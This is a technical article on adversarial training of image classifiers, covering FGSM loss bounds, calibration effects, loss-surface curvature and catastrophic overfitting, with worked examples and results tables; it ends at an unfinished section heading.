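In logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model give class +1 the probability σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cross-entropy is then softplus(−y(w · x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The margin, y(w · x + b), is positive when the model is right and grows with the probability it gives the correct class.

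The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −y σ(−margin) w. Since σ is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and FGSM moves the input to x − εy sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε times w · sign(w), which equals ε‖w‖₁. The loss on the attacked input is therefore

$$\text{softplus}\bigl(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\bigr)$$

For a linear model, no change within the radius lowers the margin by more than the fast-gradient perturbation does. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With epsilon = 0.25, the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

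The formula in their paper is instead softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w · x − b)). This is right for y = +1, but for y = −1 the factor y also reverses the sign of ε‖w‖₁, so the supposed attack lowers the loss. The mistake comes from taking the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w) for both classes.

Even here, adding the gradient penalty to the clean loss only approximates the worst-case loss. The earlier invented example had 784 weights of average size 0.1, an image with a weighted sum of 2, and ε = 0.05, so ε‖w‖₁ = 3.92. The clean loss is 0.13 and the exact worst-case loss is 2.06, but the approximation gives only 0.59. With ε = 0.005, the exact worst-case loss is 0.18 and the approximation gives 0.17. FGSM finds the right direction at both values of ε, but softplus curves upwards, so a linear approximation underestimates the increase in loss.

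### Why this is not weight decay

Adversarial training puts the term ε‖w‖₁ inside the softplus, where its effect depends on the margin. L1 weight decay penalizes the same norm but adds the penalty, λ‖w‖₁, to the training loss outside the softplus.

Suppose ‖w‖₁ rises slightly while the margin stays the same. Weight decay always adds λ to the loss per unit of increase, while adversarial training adds ε σ(ε‖w‖₁ − margin). If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the adversarial rate is 0.73ε for a margin of 0, 0.12ε for a margin of 3, and 0.0009ε for a margin of 8, so the penalty almost vanishes for inputs that the model classifies with a large margin.

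Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training. With more than two classes it becomes more pessimistic still, because it penalizes every class's weights as though a single change to the input could exploit them all, which is usually impossible. They believe this is why even a very small weight penalty was too strong in their MNIST experiments. They add that the penalty from adversarial training does not always fade. If a model is too simple to reach large margins, adversarial training makes it fit the data even worse.

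This fading limits how much adversarial training can help calibration, because the training restrains confidence only where the margin is smaller than ε‖w‖₁. Suppose some weights give every training input a margin larger than that. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin and ε‖w‖₁, which widens the gap between them and lowers the adversarial loss. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, which pushes the predicted probability of every correct label towards 1.

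Gradient penalties in deep networks have the same weakness. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) notes that penalizing the loss gradient has little or no effect once the network classifies well. A small gradient may mean only that the network is extremely confident, the same effect that made PGD unreliable in Croce and Hein's tests. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that ordinary temperature calibration significantly reduced the apparent robustness of highly overconfident models, including some adversarially trained ones.

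### Which probabilities minimize the adversarial loss

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues based their method for estimating uncertainty on this property and added adversarial training. But adversarial training computes the loss on inputs that an attacker has moved, and the attacker moves the two classes in different directions. The mix of labels at a given point in the perturbed data therefore differs from the mix in the clean data.

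Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, considered an attacker who moves each data point by at most epsilon, before seeing the model, to make the best achievable loss as high as possible. They proved that any function minimizing the adversarial loss also minimizes the ordinary loss on the attacked data. With cross-entropy, the probabilities that minimize the adversarial loss are therefore the true class probabilities of the attacked data rather than those of the original data. The theorem assumes two classes, complete knowledge of the data distribution and a free choice of function, which no real network has.

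The attacked and clean probabilities can still coincide. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives an example in which all inputs lie in two intervals, and class +1 has probability 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. If the intervals are at least 2ε apart, a function can be constant on and around each interval, so the attacker gains nothing by moving points and the clean probabilities remain optimal. The attacked and clean probabilities can differ only if the class probabilities vary over distances that the attack can bridge.

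### A worked example with two overlapping classes

In most realistic data the classes overlap and probabilities vary gradually. The following example is a fresh calculation rather than a published result. Two equally common classes have a single input x, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class +1 are

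$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

The true probability of class +1 is σ(2x), so ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data finds a weight of 2.

When the model trains only on adversarial examples with epsilon = 0.25 and its weight is positive, the attack moves every input from class +1 down by 0.25 and every input from class −1 up by 0.25. The means become 0.75 and −0.75, the variance stays at 1, and the log-odds become 1.5x. Adversarial training therefore gives a weight of 2(1 − 0.25) = 1.5. A more complicated function could not do better, because σ(1.5x) is the exact probability of class +1 for the attacked data. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs gives a weight between 1.5 and 2.

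Frank finds the same inward shift of the means for two Gaussian classes. The paper at one point states the condition as means less than 2ε apart, but this is evidently a slip, because its later formulas hold only for means more than 2ε apart. In the example here, an ε of 1 or more lets the attacker merge the classes completely, so the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for every input.

At x = 1, the ordinary model gives a probability of 0.881 and the adversarially trained model gives 0.818. The ordinary model's value matches the true probability on clean data, while the adversarially trained model's value matches it if the class means shift inward to ±0.75 at test time. If the means shift to ±0.5, the true probability is 0.731 and both models are overconfident, but the adversarially trained one is closer. The table adds a third model, trained with epsilon = 0.5, and gives the ECE over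 all inputs, computed with very narrow bins.

| Class means at test time | True probability at x = 1 | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary (weight 2) | ECE, ε = 0.25 (weight 1.5) | ECE, ε = 0.5 (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (clean) | 0.881 | 84.1% | 0 | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| ±0.75 | 0.818 | 77.3% | 4.3% | 0 | 6.3% |
| ±0.5 | 0.731 | 69.1% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 0 |

The example predicts that adversarial training makes a model somewhat underconfident on clean data and better calibrated under shifts that bring the classes closer together. The best radius depends on the size of the shift. A radius of 0.5 is ideal when the means fall to ±0.5, but it does worse than no adversarial training when they fall only to ±0.75.

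The same thing happens if the means stay fixed and independent Gaussian noise raises the variance from 1 to 4/3. The true log-odds again become 1.5x, which the model trained with epsilon = 0.25 matches exactly. Noise on an image might have a similar effect, though real corruptions also change images in other ways.

All three models in the table assign the same class to every input, clean or attacked, because each predicts class +1 whenever x is positive. Adversarial training only softens the probabilities, just as dividing the ordinary model's logits by a temperature of 1.33 would. Fitting a temperature to the adversarially trained model on clean held-out data gives 0.75, which restores the weight of 2 and removes the whole benefit under shift. Any advantage that remains after temperature scaling must come from something this example lacks.

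### What one dimension leaves out

With several inputs, adversarial training can change which inputs the model uses. Suppose the example has a second, weaker input that is independent of the first and has means of +0.25 and −0.25. Ordinary training gives the two inputs weights of 2 and 0.5. FGSM with epsilon = 0.25 can make the two classes identical on the weaker input, so adversarial training gives weights of 1.5 and 0. Clean accuracy falls from 84.9% to 84.1%, and changing the temperature cannot restore it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn from examples in their input. In its setting, even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some cases and not at all in others.

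Ignoring the weaker input helps if that input becomes unreliable. If its two means swap at test time, the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 81.8%, while the adversarially trained model's stays at 84.1%. But if the stronger input's means shrink to ±0.25, the ordinary model's accuracy is 61.9% and the adversarially trained model's is 59.9%. Adversarial training favours inputs that are hard to alter within the radius, and those may be the inputs that the test-time shift makes less reliable.

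Other shifts move both classes in the same direction, as a change in brightness might, and softer probabilities are then more accurate for one class but less accurate for the other. If both means in the one-input example rise by 0.5, the true probability of class +1 at x = 1 is 0.731, which is closer to the adversarially trained model's 0.818 than to the ordinary model's 0.881. At x = −1, the true probability of class −1 is 0.953. The models again give 0.818 and 0.881, so the ordinary model is closer.

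The example also assumes unlimited data, while real networks can fit a finite training set almost perfectly. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, showed that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit even wrong training labels and still reach nearly optimal accuracy on new data, both clean and attacked, if the perturbations are moderate. Their result does not cover calibration, and a model that fits wrong labels could still be badly overconfident. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) predicts clean and robust accuracy, but not calibration, when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

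The gradient penalty acts on training images, which complicates the prediction for deep networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms fell on training images during training but rose on test images, even with PGD training. In the same experiments, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, although the test error was still falling. This suggests that the networks were becoming overconfident, making fewer mistakes but giving the correct class a lower probability when they were wrong. The softening that the two-class example predicts may therefore be weaker on new images than on the training set.

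### Smoothing the predictions around each training point

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had a different reason to expect better uncertainty estimates from adversarial training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label at each training point, while adversarial training raises it throughout a neighbourhood of that point, which makes the predictions smoother. Ideally, the network would train on every point reached by moving each input up or down by epsilon. An MNIST image has 2^784 such points, too many to train on, so they used FGSM to pick one that is likely to raise the loss.

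The argument shows why predictions might change less abruptly, but not that the predicted probabilities are correct. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a kind of active learning in which the labeller copies the label of the nearest training point. Suppose 30% of medical scans of a certain type show a disease, and each training scan is labelled "disease" or "healthy". A flexible network can learn a probability near 1 for each training scan's label. Adversarial training then rewards the same near-certainty everywhere within epsilon of the scan, although the true probability of disease there is still about 0.3.

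Copied labels pull the probabilities towards the middle only where neighbourhoods with opposite labels overlap. In the two-class example they overlap everywhere, because unlimited data fill the whole line. On MNIST with epsilon = 0.25 they hardly overlap. Two neighbourhoods meet only if no pixel differs by more than 0.5, but nearly all pixels are either ink or blank paper, so two different digits usually differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel. A flexible enough network could therefore assign the copied label a probability near 1 throughout every neighbourhood and have almost no adversarial loss. The 2014 network's high confidence on its remaining mistakes is consistent with this, though it could have other causes.

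Smoothness also doesn't guarantee calibration. A model that gives every input a 99% chance of being a cat is perfectly smooth, but it is miscalibrated unless 99% of the inputs are cats. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss but does not explicitly enforce calibration on perturbed inputs.

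Some methods smooth the model's predictions around each input without copying the input's label to the perturbed version. Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to an input that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to predict the same thing with and without that change. The target is the probability the model already gives, so the method needs no labels. This avoids spreading an overconfident label, but it preserves any miscalibration the model already has.

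Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks were more likely to be badly calibrated on inputs that were easy to attack. Training on less certain labels for those inputs improved calibration, including under distribution shift. This is nearly the opposite of copying a label at full strength, and it suggests that vulnerability to attack may be more useful as a sign of where confidence should be lower.

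Underconfidence needs a different remedy. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects confident mistakes and neglects correct predictions made with too little confidence. It proposes adding training images altered so that the network still classifies them correctly but with very low confidence. The two-class example supports this concern because its adversarially trained models are underconfident on clean data.

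### Published theorems

No published theorem seems to show that adversarial training lowers a network's ECE on shifted data. Some theorems that appear to show this use "calibration" in another sense. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) calls a loss "adversarially calibrated" if minimizing it also minimizes classification errors under attack. Cross-entropy fails a necessary condition for this, because on an input with evenly balanced classes its average is lowest at a logit of zero, where a tiny change can flip the predicted class.

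Frank shows that this failure occurs only with unusual data, such as two classes spread evenly over the same ball of radius epsilon. If the data have a probability density and the best robust classifier is essentially unique, minimizing cross-entropy leads to the lowest possible robust error. Frank also bounds how far the robust error can be from its optimum in terms of the adversarial loss's distance from its own minimum. These guarantees cover which class a model predicts, but not whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

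The closest result on uncertainty concerns conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes intended to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method sets a threshold for including a class based on the probabilities a model gives to the correct classes of held-out examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) states a theorem that adversarially trained networks produce smaller, and so more informative, sets on average under attack. The theorem assumes that adversarial training improves accuracy under attack and that a network divides its remaining probability equally among the wrong classes.

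The printed proof has a gap. With K classes, the part of the bound that comes from wrong classes is

$$(K-1)\left(1-\frac{1-Q}{1-P}\right)^{K-2}$$

where P is the probability of the correct class and Q is the threshold for the score, which is one minus a class's probability. Qian and Xing argue that adversarial training lowers the fraction (1 − Q)/(1 − P) and that the bound falls with it. But for fractions between 0 and 1 and more than two classes, the printed expression rises as the fraction falls, so taken literally the argument points the other way. Their experiments are better evidence than the proof. Adversarially trained networks produced substantially smaller sets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet, although the test attacks were one-step FGSM, which can overstate robustness.

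*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) deals with calibration in the ordinary sense. It derives worst-case bounds on the Brier score of a classifier under attack, and approximate bounds on its ECE. These bounds certify an existing model and do not predict what adversarial training will do to it. The paper also introduces attacks that directly target calibration, and reports that training against them can improve calibration.

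## How training changes the measured loss surface

Adversarial training flattens the input loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the image with the weights held fixed. But most measurements suggest that it sharpens the weight loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights with the data held fixed.

The loss surface over the weights and the one over the input image are easy to confuse because researchers use the same words for both. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses "adversarial loss landscape" for the loss as a function of the weights, while *AdaGAT* (Liu et al., 2025) uses it for plots of the loss as the image changes. A claim that a flatter landscape makes a network more robust could therefore refer to either surface.

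### Measuring curvature around an image

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so a straight slope has zero curvature however steep it is. For a function of many inputs, the second derivatives form a square matrix called the Hessian. The input Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, estimated these eigenvalues without computing the whole matrix. The product of the Hessian H with any direction z needs only two gradients:

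$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

The distance h was deliberately kept from becoming too small. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so its logits have zero curvature at almost every point, even though the slope changes from one piece to the next. A larger h captures those changes across the neighbourhood that matters to an attacker.

One study compared ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made 20 more passes through CIFAR-10 using examples from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. Starting from an already trained network helped isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. On average over 100 test images, the ordinary network had a few very large eigenvalues, and fine-tuning reduced them sharply. The same happened on SVHN, a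 dataset of photographed house numbers.

The accuracy figures on CIFAR-10 support this result without relying on the Hessian estimate. The radius is 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM is the best possible attack when the loss is linear. Before fine-tuning, PGD lowered accuracy far more than FGSM did, which indicates a strongly curved loss. After fine-tuning, PGD lowered accuracy by only about four points more than FGSM.

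Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that a linear loss is good for robustness, which seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. The two views are compatible if one separates slope from curvature. A steep linear loss makes a network vulnerable, and at any given steepness, upward curvature makes it more vulnerable.

### Why curvature helps an attacker

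Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues support this with a calculation for two classes. The network makes a mistake when the loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Let c be the gap between the current loss and that threshold, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u the corresponding direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the length of the smallest change r* that causes a mistake satisfies

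$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)\le \lVert r^*\rVert \le \frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right)$$

The lower bound holds because a change of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + να²/2. The upper bound comes from moving along u, which may not be the best direction for the attacker.

For example, suppose the correct class has probability 0.82, so c is 0.5, and the gradient has length 1. With no curvature, the attacker needs a change of length 0.5. The lower bound on this length falls to 0.33 when ν is 3 and to 0.17 when ν is 24.

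The upper and lower bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. The average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. In the example with ν = 24, even a cosine of 0.43 gives an upper bound of 0.19, close to the lower bound of 0.17.

But the calculation holds the slope fixed, while adversarial training also changes the slope. It therefore can't show how much of a trained network's robustness comes from lower curvature.

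### CURE: flattening the surface directly

Lower curvature could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature directly with a method they call CURE (curvature regularization). It minimizes

$$\ell(x)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the gradient hardly changes along this direction. Unlike adversarial training, CURE never asks the network to classify an altered image correctly.

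Ordinary trained networks were trained further with CURE for 20 passes over the training data. The table compares the results with published figures for adversarial training. The attack was 20-step PGD with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 10-step PGD with a radius of 12/255 on SVHN.

| Dataset and network | Measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
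| | Robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| | Robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | 96.3% | 91.1% | 93% |
| | Robust accuracy | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

CURE reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Networks trained with CURE had curvature very similar to that of adversarially fine-tuned networks, and their robust accuracy rose as their curvature fell. This is good evidence that flattening the loss surface with respect to the input causes much of the robustness.

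CURE does not isolate the effect of curvature, because its penalty also falls if every gradient shrinks, so it may reduce both slope and curvature. The remaining gap of four to seven points could come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or from badly chosen settings, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also checked whether CURE merely hid the gradient from the attacker. The WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy against 100-step PGD and 44.5% against an attack that uses no gradients. These checks predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

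### Slope and curvature on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet with AutoAttack. They trained one version of a Swin Transformer, a transformer-based image classifier, on three-step PGD examples and another only on unaltered images with the l1 gradient penalty from the previous section.

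| Training | Clean | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a radius of 8/255, it reached 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training.

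Earlier gradient penalties had performed much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced this to the activation function. A 50-layer ResNet trained with the penalty had a robust accuracy of 6.8% with rectified linear units, whose slope jumps at zero, and 30.0% with GELU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, the same change raised robust accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

Across 3,200 validation images, the average gradient length of the input loss surface fell from 28.7 in the ordinary network to 0.31 in both robust ones. The largest curvature fell from around a million to below one.

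Some of that fall could reflect the smaller gradients, so they also divided curvature by gradient length. This normalized curvature averaged around 10,000 for the ordinary network, 2.15 with the gradient penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. The ordinary network's average is imprecise because the standard deviation is about ten times the average, but the distribution across images also shifted by more than three orders of magnitude.

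Logistic regression shows why normalizing helps. When the model is extremely confident, its curvature, σ(margin)σ(−margin)‖w‖², almost vanishes along with its gradient. Dividing the curvature by the gradient length leaves σ(margin)‖w‖, which does not vanish. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 still lowers this ratio without changing any predicted class, so low normalized curvature can partly reflect lower confidence. A thousandfold drop would require an enormous temperature, so lower confidence is unlikely to explain the whole difference on ImageNet.

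The same study gives an example in which small gradients did not indicate robustness. Ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25% of images for an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, and the average l1 gradient norm on those images was 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

Flatness at the clean image also doesn't fully determine robustness. The two robust Swin networks had almost the same normalized curvature there, but their robust accuracy differed by 4.5 points. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images towards their attacked versions, slope and curvature grew faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty than in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to flatten the surface farther from the image, presumably because it trains on points there.

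In another experiment, they trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in the image, without penalizing gradient size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy and 76.8% clean accuracy. A network can therefore gain robustness without a direct penalty on slope or curvature, although this training may have flattened the surface indirectly.

Newer work still uses flatness as evidence that a defence works. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss as a function of the input and reports a flatter surface for networks trained with a new loss function. Each plot covers only the gradient direction and one random direction, so it can miss a steep rise in other directions.

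These flatness results do not necessarily apply to FGSM training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM examples with random starting points, and it eventually showed catastrophic overfitting, which distorts the input surface.

### Why the weight surface is harder to descend

Training adjusts a network's weights, so the shape of the loss surface over those weights affects how easy the network is to train. In adversarial training, the height of this surface is the loss after the attack. Because the attack depends on the weights, changing them can also change the adversarial examples.

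Liu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with one input, x = 1, one weight, θ, and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). The attacker can move x by up to ε to make θx as large as possible. The best attack moves x to 1 + ε if θ is positive and to 1 − ε if θ is negative, so it switches abruptly at θ = 0.

With ε = 0.6, the slope of the attacked loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0. The loss still falls as θ becomes more negative, so training can find a useful classifier. With ε = 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The best model then ignores its input and always returns a probability of one half.

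Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough perturbation radius, epsilon, has this effect on linear classifiers in general. For nonlinear networks, they showed that the gradient with respect to the weights can change suddenly even when the weights barely move, which does not happen in ordinary training on a smooth loss. Their bound on the size of this jump grows in proportion to epsilon.

In experiments with PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained with a large perturbation radius had small gradients at the start and took longer to leave its poor initial state. Near the end of training, its gradients were still large, while those of a normally trained network had almost vanished. The largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian also grew with the radius, so the networks ended in sharper minima.

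To check the cause, they moved the weights a short distance in opposite directions along the line of greatest curvature. The adversarial perturbations for the two resulting networks were much less alike than those for two networks moved the same distance along a random line. This fits the explanation that sudden changes in the attack make the surface rough.

Starting training with a small perturbation radius and gradually increasing it can make the rough loss surface less of an obstacle. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this schedule slightly lowered the error under a strong version of PGD, from 57.3% to 55.7%, with almost no change in clean error.

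### Sharper minima and the generalization gap

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* that sharpness grows with the radius under l2 attacks, but only for a very unusual case. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero for each training input separately. With finite weights, this requires the radius to equal the length of every input, so the attack can turn every image into zeros, and the model gives both classes a probability of one half.

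The general formula in their appendix contains a term proportional to ε/‖w‖, so for fixed weights, part of the curvature grows with the radius ε. In their measurements on a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 0s from 1s, the three largest eigenvalues also rose almost linearly with ε. Random noise of the same size sharpened the surface much less.

Yamada and colleagues found the same pattern in plots of ResNet-18's loss surface over its weights. They also attacked training and test images with PGD at the radius used in training, and compared the model's accuracy on the two sets.

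| Radius | CIFAR-10 training accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | SVHN gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 69.7% | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| 8/255 | 63.8% | 51.0% | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| 12/255 | 50.8% | 36.7% | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| 16/255 | 47.6% | 25.6% | 22.0 | 31.3 |

Sharpness and the gap grew together, but a larger radius also makes the task harder. The table therefore doesn't show that the sharper surface caused the gap.

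Better evidence would come from flattening the weight surface directly, as CURE does for the input surface. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is meant to do this. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) explains that AWP first finds adversarial images, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on those images. The network is trained to keep the loss low despite both changes. Yamada and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues introduced AWP in 2020 and found that it improved robust accuracy, and that networks with flatter weight surfaces had smaller gaps. There would be little need for AWP if adversarial training already led to flat minima.

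### Problems with measuring flatness

The measured sharpness of the weight surface partly depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured curvature but leaves every prediction the same. A common correction, filter normalization, scales each weight perturbation to the size of the weights it affects. Yamada and colleagues used it for their plots, while Liu and colleagues corrected their eigenvalues for the scale of the loss but not for the scale of the weights.

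*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) raises the same scaling problem and notes that Hessian measurements usually keep the adversarial examples fixed. Such measurements leave out the changes in the attack that Liu and colleagues identified as a source of roughness. The study recomputes the attack for its own plots. Under mild attacks, decentralized training across several machines tended to find flatter models than centralized training. This comparison is between versions of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that any of them finds flatter models than ordinary training does.

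Flatness on the training data may also differ from flatness on new data. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compared adding random noise to the weights during training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the most harmful small change to the weights. Both methods train networks to tolerate changes in their weights, and neither is adversarial training in the sense used here. On CIFAR-100, one network trained with noise had a flatter training surface than all the SAM networks shown, but two of the SAM networks were flatter on test data. Flatness on the training data did not predict how well networks performed with noisy weights.

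The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* calls the relationship between flatness and generalization "subtle" but still supports the idea that flat minima help generalization.

### Do flat minima give calibrated confidence?

Flat minima also appear in an argument about uncertainty. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, trained a model that outlines objects in images, using adversarial changes to colour and shape. They suggest that this training flattens the loss surface and that the model becomes more uncertain in regions where robustness is difficult to achieve. They present this as an interpretation. Turning it into an argument that adversarial training improves calibration through flat minima takes four steps:

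| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input | Measured for DeepFool and PGD examples |
| It leads to flat minima in the weights | Measurements for PGD point the other way |
| Flat minima generalize better | Correlations, with exceptions |
| Networks in flat minima have calibrated confidence | Assumed |

The move from the first step to the second confuses the loss surface over inputs with the loss surface over weights. Zhou and colleagues describe solutions that are less sensitive to style and deformation, which are changes to the input. They also appeal to PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the expected loss of a model whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, so the relevant flatness there is in the weights. Their colour and shape changes differ from PGD perturbations and might affect the weight surface differently,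 but that would have to be measured separately.

The last step is somewhat plausible, because a flat minimum could guarantee a low loss on new data if the bound applies to cross-entropy. But low cross-entropy alone doesn't establish good calibration. The usual guarantee also assumes that new data come from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

A flatter minimum can even go with worse calibration. Suppose a logistic regression model classifies every training image correctly with a margin of 2, or a confidence of 0.88. It has the same confidence on test images and classifies 88% of them correctly, so it is calibrated. Multiplying all its weights by four flattens the training loss and raises every margin to 8 and the confidence to 0.9997, but changes no predictions. The model is now overconfident on test images by about 12 percentage points.

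The curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. As p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.0003, the curvature falls by a factor of about 300. Even when the weight changes used to test flatness are scaled in proportion to the larger weights, the surface is about 20 times flatter than before.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments also give little support to a general link between adversarial training and calibration. Their method lowered average ECE from 12.3% to 11.7%, while PGD training raised it to 13.0%.

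## When one-step training fails

Catastrophic overfitting, the main risk of one-step training, happens when a network learns to defeat FGSM without becoming robust.

### Resisting FGSM without becoming robust

If the loss rises at first but falls again within the distance epsilon, FGSM's single step overshoots the peak. Take an invented two-class model whose loss at a distance of t/255 along the FGSM direction is

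$$L(t) = 0.2 + 0.4t - 0.05t^2$$

At the clean image, the loss is 0.2, so the correct class has a probability of 0.82. Extrapolating linearly from the slope there gives a loss of 3.4 at t = 8, but the actual loss is 0.2 again, and the model classifies the FGSM example as confidently as the clean image. At t = 4, the loss is 1.0 and the correct class has a probability of only 0.37, so the model misclassifies the image. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches this point in two steps. FGSM training at a radius of 8/255 never trains on it, so it does nothing to remove the peak in the loss.

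In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar shape in a real network. They trained it with a fixed radius of 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. After the failure, the network had high accuracy against a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy against one of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. A network trained with one fixed and fairly large step can lower its training loss just by lowering the loss at the point where the step lands.

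Signs of the problem appeared before it had a name. One was label leaking, in which Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks could predict the correct label from the FGSM perturbation. Another was gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues identified in one-step training in 2017 and attributed to the loss surface becoming curved near the data.

### The collapse in a training run

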